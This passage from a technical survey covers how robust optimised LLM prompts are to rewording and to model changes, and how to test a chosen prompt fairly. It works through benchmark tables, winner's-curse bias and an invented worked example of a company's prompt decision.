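| Swapped objects, Llama 3 8B (Claude) | 50.0% | 64.5% | 66.8% | 72.3% | 78.5% |
| Counting, Llama 3 8B (Claude) | 80.0% | 82.0% | 84.3% | 89.5% | 93.6% |
| Counting, GPT-3.5 (GPT-4o) | 77.9% | 88.0% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B (GPT-4o) | 88.6% | 89.6% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 89.7% |
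| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B (either) | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Swapped objects, Gemini 1.5 Pro (either) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Across all 40 comparisons, TARE beat TextGrad by an average of 2.6 points and ATARE beat it by 3.6. Neither ever scored below TextGrad or Revolve. Most of the test sets have only 100 questions, so a gap of less than about six points could easily be due to chance. Their consistency across comparisons is therefore better evidence than any single row. However, the comparisons share test questions, so they aren't 40 independent results.

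GSM8K is a much larger test, so its figures are the most precise. Both methods beat TextGrad there by only about one point on average, compared with 4.5 points for ATARE on the three small tests. GSM8K may leave less room for a better prompt, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about expecting gains of ten points.

All the methods ran for twelve rounds, but they made different numbers of calls. On each batch of three, a search that runs only its current prompt needs three calls, while TARE needs 27. Some of TARE's advantage could come from this extra testing, and a comparison with equal numbers of calls would show how much. The target models are also old.

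### No test on new rewordings

The main results give each prompt's accuracy in its final wording. Wan and colleagues conclude that their prompts stay accurate under paraphrasing, but neither version of the paper reports how well new rewordings of a finished prompt score. TARE's prompts could therefore be more accurate than TextGrad's but just as sensitive to rewording.

The paper's other experiments don't fill this gap. One removed parts of the method, such as the search for bad rewordings, and accuracy fell. Another replaced GPT-4o with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, either to write rewordings or to revise prompts. Accuracy fell by less than 5% except when Llama revised prompts for the task with swapped objects.

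A third experiment varied the number of rewordings from one to eight. Accuracy was only slightly lower with one than with three, and barely changed above three. With only one rewording, the second step can't select the worst, so the revision is based on whatever the stronger model wrote. Testing some rewording evidently helps, but looking for the worst of several seems to add little to accuracy. It might add more to steadiness, which the experiment didn't measure.

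### Changes in the item

Rewording the item can also make a prompt fail, even when the instruction stays the same. In *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, PertBench, to test this and a search method, PGO, to improve the results.

PertBench contains altered texts for six classification datasets, a summarisation dataset and a text simplification dataset. GPT-3.5 made nine kinds of change, which Shi and colleagues divide into two groups:

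- P1, which leaves the sentence structure alone: typos, changed letters, extra characters and a meaningless handle added to the text
- P2, which rewrites the text: synonyms, deleted unimportant words, added neutral words, paraphrases and changed syntax

Synonyms lowered performance on all three kinds of task, while extra characters did not lower it on any. But GPT-3.5 was told both to keep the meaning and to make a model do badly. Shi and colleagues checked the altered texts with edit distances and similarity scores, so the results have the same limits as those of *PromptRobust*.

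PGO starts from a hand-written instruction and runs for five rounds. In each round, a language model alters a few training texts, five for P1 and three for P2. For P1, it applies the changes to the same text one after another. For P2, it makes a separate version for each change, since several rewrites in a row could lose the text's meaning. The model then describes how the altered texts differ from the originals and condenses this description into general guidance. Using this guidance, it rewrites the instruction and paraphrases the result to produce more candidates. PGO keeps the candidate that scores best on the altered texts.

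Shi and colleagues call the guidance a "pseudo gradient" because it gives the search a direction, as a gradient does in training. The guidance is ordinary text, so the method works with black-box access.

The next table shows results on altered texts with GPT-3.5, averaged over P1 and P2. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and SARI scores simplified texts by comparing their edits with those of human writers. EvoPrompt searches for prompts by combining and mutating them with a genetic algorithm.

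| Instruction | Classification accuracy | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Simplification (SARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 72.9% | 15.0 | 36.6 |
| EvoPrompt | 50.0% | 17.4 | 45.6 |
| PGO without altered texts | 70.7% | 18.2 | 45.5 |
| PGO | 74.3% | 21.6 | 46.8 |

The paper's average accuracy of 73.2% for PGO covers only P2. On classification, PGO beat the hand-written instructions by just 1.4 points, and much of this gain came from TREC, a set of questions to sort by type. A more informative comparison is with PGO's own search on unaltered texts, which found worse instructions than the hand-written ones. Adding altered texts to that search raised its accuracy by 3.6 points.

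EvoPrompt's average is low mostly because its instructions were flawed. Shi and colleagues explain that it scored 1.5% on TREC because its instruction garbled the list of allowed answers. That instruction would probably have failed on unaltered questions too.

It is unclear whether PGO's instructions lose less accuracy when a text changes. One table in the paper compares PGO's accuracy with and without changes for GPT-4o-mini. But the same six figures appear in another table as PGO's accuracy under P1 and P2, so at least one table is mislabeled.

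A run of PGO used between 26,000 and about a million tokens, depending on how long the texts were. Shi and colleagues report at least 4.2 million tokens for EvoPrompt on one of the short-text datasets.

Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, have the model repair each question before answering it. They show a language model pairs of damaged and clean questions and ask it to write an instruction for correcting such damage. The model applies this instruction to each new question, then answers the corrected version under a second instruction. On six arithmetic tests, average accuracy was 84.3% with clean questions. Scrambled letters lowered it to 77.5%, and the repair raised it to 82.2%. Irrelevant facts lowered it to 58.9%, and the repair raised it to 74.0%.

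The repair step takes an extra call for every item. It is also unlikely to help with synonyms, because a question that uses "purchase" instead of "buy" contains no error to correct.

### Worst cases among groups of items

Some searches consider the worst-case group of items rather than the worst-case wording. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes two. GPO uses unlabelled items from a new source to find a prompt that also works there. DRO-InstructZero looks for a prompt that performs well under the least favourable mix of items within some distance of the test data. Someone who uses one fixed instruction for different kinds of customers may need such a search more than TARE.

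Any worst-case score understates a prompt's improvement when raising the lowest result leaves another result as the lowest. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines this problem for groups, and it also applies to rewordings. If a revision of prompt B in the opening table raised its third rewording from 67% to 90% and changed nothing else, the worst case would rise only to 82%, the next-lowest score.

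Picking the best-scoring prompt can also make a gain look larger than it is. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, the best of 36 prompts raised the score for the worst group by 0.019. But if none of the 36 had been better than the starting prompt, the best of them would still have shown an average gain of 0.027 from random variation. TARE chooses between only two prompts per round, but it repeats the choice twelve times, so its worst-case scores during the search could be too favourable for the same reason.

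### Combining several pieces of feedback

Two runs of the same search can produce prompts of very different quality, even if rewording those prompts barely changes their scores. This can happen with methods like TextGrad because they depend on criticism from a language model, and that criticism may point to a different cause for the same errors each time.

*Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (Davari, Garg and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRAS, a method that reduces this variation in two ways. First, it collects six critiques of the same errors and uses a model to merge them into one set of advice, keeping the points that recur. Second, from the third or fourth round on, it also collects feedback on which parts of the prompt led to correct answers and should stay. Without this feedback, a revision that fixes one error can delete an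 instruction that was working.

They added both to PromptAgent, an existing method that searches a tree of prompt revisions, and ran each version five times with GPT-3.5. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Task | PromptAgent | With merged criticism | TRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging causes | 58.6% (4.0) | 60.8% (2.4) | 64.4% (2.2) |
| Naming shapes from drawing code | 52.1% (4.9) | 57.8% (3.2) | 63.3% (1.2) |
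| Reading a table of penguins | 65.1% (5.0) | 66.1% (2.4) | 68.6% (1.9) |
| Comparing biomedical sentences (Biosses) | 62.5% (4.2) | 67.0% (2.9) | 70.4% (2.0) |
| Entailment (CB) | 81.7% (3.2) | 84.2% (2.0) | 85.7% (3.5) |

Merging the criticism made the results more consistent on all five tasks. The full method was even more accurate, but on CB its results varied slightly more than PromptAgent's. Asking for more than about six replies made the results worse, because the merged advice became too general. TRAS needed between 2,600 and 11,200 calls per run, slightly fewer than PromptAgent.

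The standard deviations understate how uncertain the scores would be on new questions, because all five runs used the same test questions. Biosses has only 40, so each question is worth 2.5 points.

The method also helped when Davari and colleagues moved finished prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. On the penguin task, the unchanged prompt scored 95.8% on GPT-4o. Running PromptAgent again lowered the score to 92.3%, apparently because early revisions deleted useful instructions, while TRAS raised it to 98.0%. Someone who changes models should therefore test the old prompt first and keep it as a candidate in any new search.

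These results are about how consistent the search is from run to run. Davari and colleagues didn't reword the final prompts, so five runs could reach similar accuracies with five fragile prompts. TARE could use merged criticism, but there appears to be no published test of the combination.

### Training the model instead

Someone who has a model's weights can train the model to tolerate rewordings. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) criticizes prompt searches because people have to run them again for new uses, whereas training changes the model once for all its prompts.

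Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, use a form of latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's hidden states instead of its text. They first find the largest disturbance that hardly affects how well the model predicts the right answer, as a stand-in for a distant paraphrase. They then train the model to answer well despite it. They tested the method on 100 requests with ten human-checked paraphrases each, and measured how often a judge model rated the model's worst answer to a request above GPT-4's. This rate was 0.5 to 4 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

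A simpler approach is to include several paraphrases of each prompt in the training data. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh found that the paraphrases pulled 57% of the trained parameters in opposite directions, and developed two methods to resolve these conflicts. The other training methods in the comparison improved performance but didn't reliably make the results for a single example vary less between prompts.

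## Testing the chosen prompt before relying on it

The prompt that a search selects usually scores lower on new examples than it did during the search. This happens because the search picks the candidate with the highest score, which is due partly to good wording and partly to luck with the examples.

### Why the winner looks too good

Suppose a search compares 31 wordings on 100 solved examples, as COPLE does for each word it tries to replace, and every wording has a true accuracy of 50%. Each measured score then has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 31 scores would average about 60%, two standard errors above the true accuracy, even though all the wordings are equally good.

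The errors are not independent, because the search tests every wording on the same 100 examples. If the sample happens to be easy, all 31 scores rise together, which doesn't help one wording beat another. Only the examples on which the wordings differ can do that. Let $q$ be the share of examples that one of two equally good wordings gets right and the other gets wrong. With $K$ candidates and $n$ examples, the winner's score is too high by about

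$$\kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average highest value among $K$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.0 for 4 candidates, 2.1 for 31 and 2.7 for 186.

| Examples on which two wordings differ | Best of 31 looks better by (100 examples) | Best of 31 looks better by (1,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated answers) | 10.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 20% | 6.5 points | 2.1 points |
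| 10% | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 2% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

In a real search, some wordings are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$, and luck adds differences with a standard deviation of $e$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

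$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}.$$

When wording and luck each account for about three points, half of the lead is real.

A fresh test set removes the bias because the winning prompt's luck on the old examples doesn't carry over to new ones. Its score on the new examples can still be too high or too low, but the error averages zero. This works only if the prompt was chosen beforehand. If someone tests ten finalists on the fresh set and reports the highest score, that score is biased upward again because the set was used to pick the winner.

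### The size of the bias in real searches

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of examples. In their main study, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 new examples when the set had 16 examples, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

They found the same bias in GEPA, which rewrites whole instructions. The next table shows GEPA's results with 16 validation examples. Banking77 is a set of bank customers' questions to sort by topic.

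| Task | Gain on the 16 examples | Gain on 600 new examples |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation examples, the two gains differed by at most 3 points.

A search can pick a good prompt even when that prompt's score is inflated. In the OPRO experiments, Yang and colleagues found that training accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher than test accuracy. But when they set aside a validation set, accuracy on it rose and fell with training accuracy, so the top-scoring instructions were still good choices.

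Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, warn that the bias can even reverse the choice between a searched prompt and the default. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the winners' reported scores were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value. This reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, not the winner's true accuracy, and the weights are so even that a prompt scoring 30% counts only about 1.1 times as much as one scoring 20%. Part of the gap is therefore the winner's real lead. The same tables allow a fairer comparison with a method that picks the winner on one part of the questions, scores it on the rest, and averages ten such splits. That method's scores are only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winners' reported scores.

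Testing on even a small set of unused examples helps. When Hu and Tang scored the first and final instructions on 64 such examples, the reported gain was no longer biased on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large for judging a gain of two or three points.

### A test procedure

1. Before the search, set aside test examples that it will never use, and remove any that nearly repeat a search example. If the smallest gain worth having is two points, this takes about a thousand examples even when few answers change.
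2. Write down the rule for switching prompts before seeing any results.
3. Run the original and the new prompt on the fresh examples at least twice each, with the same settings and scoring rule.
4. Reword both prompts by a method that the search didn't use, with the same number of rewordings for each, and have raters check the meaning.
5. Report the median and the worst score across wordings beside the best one, along with the number of wordings and examples, the exact model version and the date.

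The fourth step matters because a search can adapt to the style of whatever wrote its rewordings. Shi and colleagues found that prompts optimised directly on machine-altered texts did worse than unoptimised prompts on texts altered by people. Those alterations changed the items, but the same could happen with instructions. TARE's acceptance test doesn't rule this out, because the same model writes the rewordings for both the search and the test. If a language model wrote the search's rewordings, a few colleagues can write the new ones.

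The worst score among several wordings usually reflects some bad luck in the choice of test examples, so it is biased downward, just as the best score is biased upward. Testing the worst-scoring wording again on other examples gives a fairer estimate.

### One case from first measurement to decision

In this example with invented figures, a company uses a model to decide whether a customer's email reports a billing problem. Its hand-written instruction gets 78 of 100 emails with known answers right, and a word-by-word search finds an instruction that gets 87 right. Before the search, the company set aside other emails for testing and decided that it would switch only if the gain on those emails was clearly larger than chance would produce. The new instruction's worst rewording also had to score no more than two points below the old instruction's worst rewording.

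The company runs both instructions twice on 800 new emails. The original averages 79.0% accuracy and the new one 81.0%, so the nine-point gain has shrunk to two. For each email, the company calculates the share of correct runs under each instruction and subtracts the original's share from the new one's.

| Difference | −1 | −½ | 0 | +½ | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of emails | 20 | 40 | 660 | 48 | 32 |

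The differences add up to 16, which is 2.0 points when spread over 800 emails. Their standard deviation is 0.30, so the standard error of the gain is

$$\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{800}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points and includes zero. By the company's rule, this is enough to keep the original.

The company also wants to know what happens when staff edit the text, so colleagues write six rewordings of each instruction.

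| | Original | From the search |
|---|---|---|
| Score during the search | 78% | 87% |
| New emails, two runs | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| Median of seven wordings | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| Worst of seven wordings | 76.9% | 73.6% |
| That worst wording on 800 more emails | 77.5% | 74.8% |

The two instructions have almost equal medians. Each one's worst wording does better on the second set of emails, as expected, but the new instruction's worst wording still scores 2.7 points lower than the original's, so the company keeps the original.

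A real gain of two points is compatible with the data, so the result doesn't show that the two instructions are equally good. The company would need about 1,800 emails for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Testing that many may be worth the effort if a single program sends the instruction and nobody edits it. If the average gain had been five points with the same spread, the interval would have been 2.9 to 7.1, and a company with that result should switch.

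The whole test takes 14,400 calls, compared with 19,600 for a full COPLE search on a nine-word instruction. The first comparison takes 3,200 calls, so someone with a small budget can stop there if the gain could be due to chance.

### Moving a prompt to another model or task

A test result applies only to the model that produced the answers. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six search methods on eight models using chess puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They then gave the best prompts to the other models unchanged. Of 49 such transfers, 31 raised average accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt that most improved its own model's score, on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

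The prompt found for Jev 1.13 raised all seven, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Jev picks a move from a list instead of writing text, so its answers can't have the wrong format. The prompt may have helped so widely because the search on Jev could gain only from better advice about chess. This would fit with *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, which reports that instructions about meaning transfer reliably between models, while output formats and provider-specific conventions need adapting.

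Other studies give a less favourable picture. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that moving an optimised prompt to another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, on 400 items from a hard entailment test. On programming problems, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PromptBridge* that the best prompt for GPT-5 scored 68.7% on Llama-3.1-70B, whose own best prompt scored 79.5%. On GPT-5, Llama's best prompt scored only 2.4 points below GPT-5's own. These gaps compare a moved prompt with one that a search had fitted to the new model, so they don't show that the moved prompt was worse than an ordinary one. Davari and colleagues found that prompts moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o beat the default prompts on all five tasks, by 1.0 to 3.4 points.

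Findings differ on whether models rank prompts similarly. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that agreement between different models' rankings was only 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings. But in *S2LPP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues found consistent preferences across models of different sizes on question answering and entailment, and used a small model to choose prompt templates for a larger one. A small model may therefore help draw up a shortlist, but the final comparison should use the model the prompt is meant for.

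A prompt found on one task can also help on closely related tasks. OPRO's "Take a deep breath" instruction, found on GSM8K, scored 95.3% on the arithmetic problems of MultiArith and 54.3% on the algebra questions of AQuA, compared with 85.7% and 44.9% for "Let's think step by step". But when Lesort and colleagues had three models play short games against a chess engine, the prompts that had helped with puzzles did not improve the average quality of moves by a statistically significant amount.

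### New versions of the same model

A model update can break an unchanged prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept two prompts fixed while changing the model version. Both prompts asked the model to grade a text's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as correct if it matched a human's.

| Update | Simple prompt | Prompt with a question list |
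|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 52.3% |

The same GPT update lowered the simple prompt's score by 20 points and raised the other prompt's by six. Repeated runs of the Gemini models varied by less than 0.1 points, so random variation is unlikely to explain changes this large. The simple prompt's grades still correlated with the human grades almost as well as before (0.56, down from 0.61). Much of its loss may therefore come from the new model using the four grades differently, which a clearer description of each grade might fix.

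Average accuracy can improve even when new errors appear. With the simple prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7% of the items that the older version had graded correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify these items in advance, and found none that worked across tasks.

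Models are especially likely to stop meeting requirements that a prompt leaves unstated. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, checked whether answers met requirements such as being easy to skim, across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Drops of more than 20 points were almost twice as common when the prompt didn't mention the requirement. A minor GPT-4o update made skimmable answers 48% less likely. The models followed long lists of requirements less well, so it is better to state the important ones and test for the rest than to list them all.

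Some failures after a change of model are unrelated to the prompt's wording. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications whose model had been withdrawn. Some hid the resulting error, including one that identified every dog as a golden retriever. Others failed because the replacement model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted. Anyone who sees a sudden drop in performance should check for such errors before searching for a new prompt.

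The fresh examples and rewordings from the first test are useful again at each update. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio runs a fixed set of tests on each new version, changes only the prompts that fail, and then retests everything. Tursio's first move to a new model took a couple of months, and this procedure cut that to a couple of weeks. But once a test set has helped choose several prompts, it is part of the search and needs new examples from time to time.

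### Voting and looser answer formats

A program can give the model each item under several wordings of the prompt and take the most common answer, or the average if the answers are numbers, instead of searching for one good wording. This method needs solved examples only for testing.

Voting helps only if the wordings lead to different mistakes. The table below shows invented results for two sets of 100 yes-or-no questions, with each question asked in three wordings.

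| | Right under all 3 | Right under 2 | Right under 1 | Right under none | Average wording | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 70 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 81.7% | 85% |
| Set B | 70 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 78.3% | 75% |

The vote gives a correct result when two of the three answers are right, and a wrong one when only one is right. Set B has more questions where only one is right, so voting lowers accuracy there. Voting can't help with the ten questions that the model answers wrongly under every wording.

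A search takes a fixed number of model calls, while voting across several wordings adds calls for every item. Voting with three wordings takes two more calls per item than using one, so a search of 19,600 calls takes as many as voting adds over 9,800 items. If the two give similar gains, voting needs fewer extra calls for a few thousand items, or when the model changes so often that the search would need repeating. Search needs fewer for a service that handles a million items with the same model. Evidence from a related problem suggests that search isn't always the better choice. Hu and Tang cite a 2026 study in which searching for better programs to run AI agents didn't consistently beat using the same budget for extra computation on each task.

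Accepting more answer formats takes no extra model calls, so it is the best first step when the scoring program rejects correct answers. But the new rule can also accept wrong answers. For example, a program that looks for the word "billing" anywhere in a reply will accept "This is not a billing problem". Once the program interprets answers correctly, accepting more formats can't raise accuracy.

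A search is most likely to improve accuracy enough to justify its model calls when the starting prompt is poor. Hu and Tang restarted one of their searches from an already competent instruction, using 16 examples to compare rewrites. In the first four runs on each task, accuracy on those examples rose by an average of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. On new examples, it fell by 2.2 points on TREC and didn't change on Banking77.
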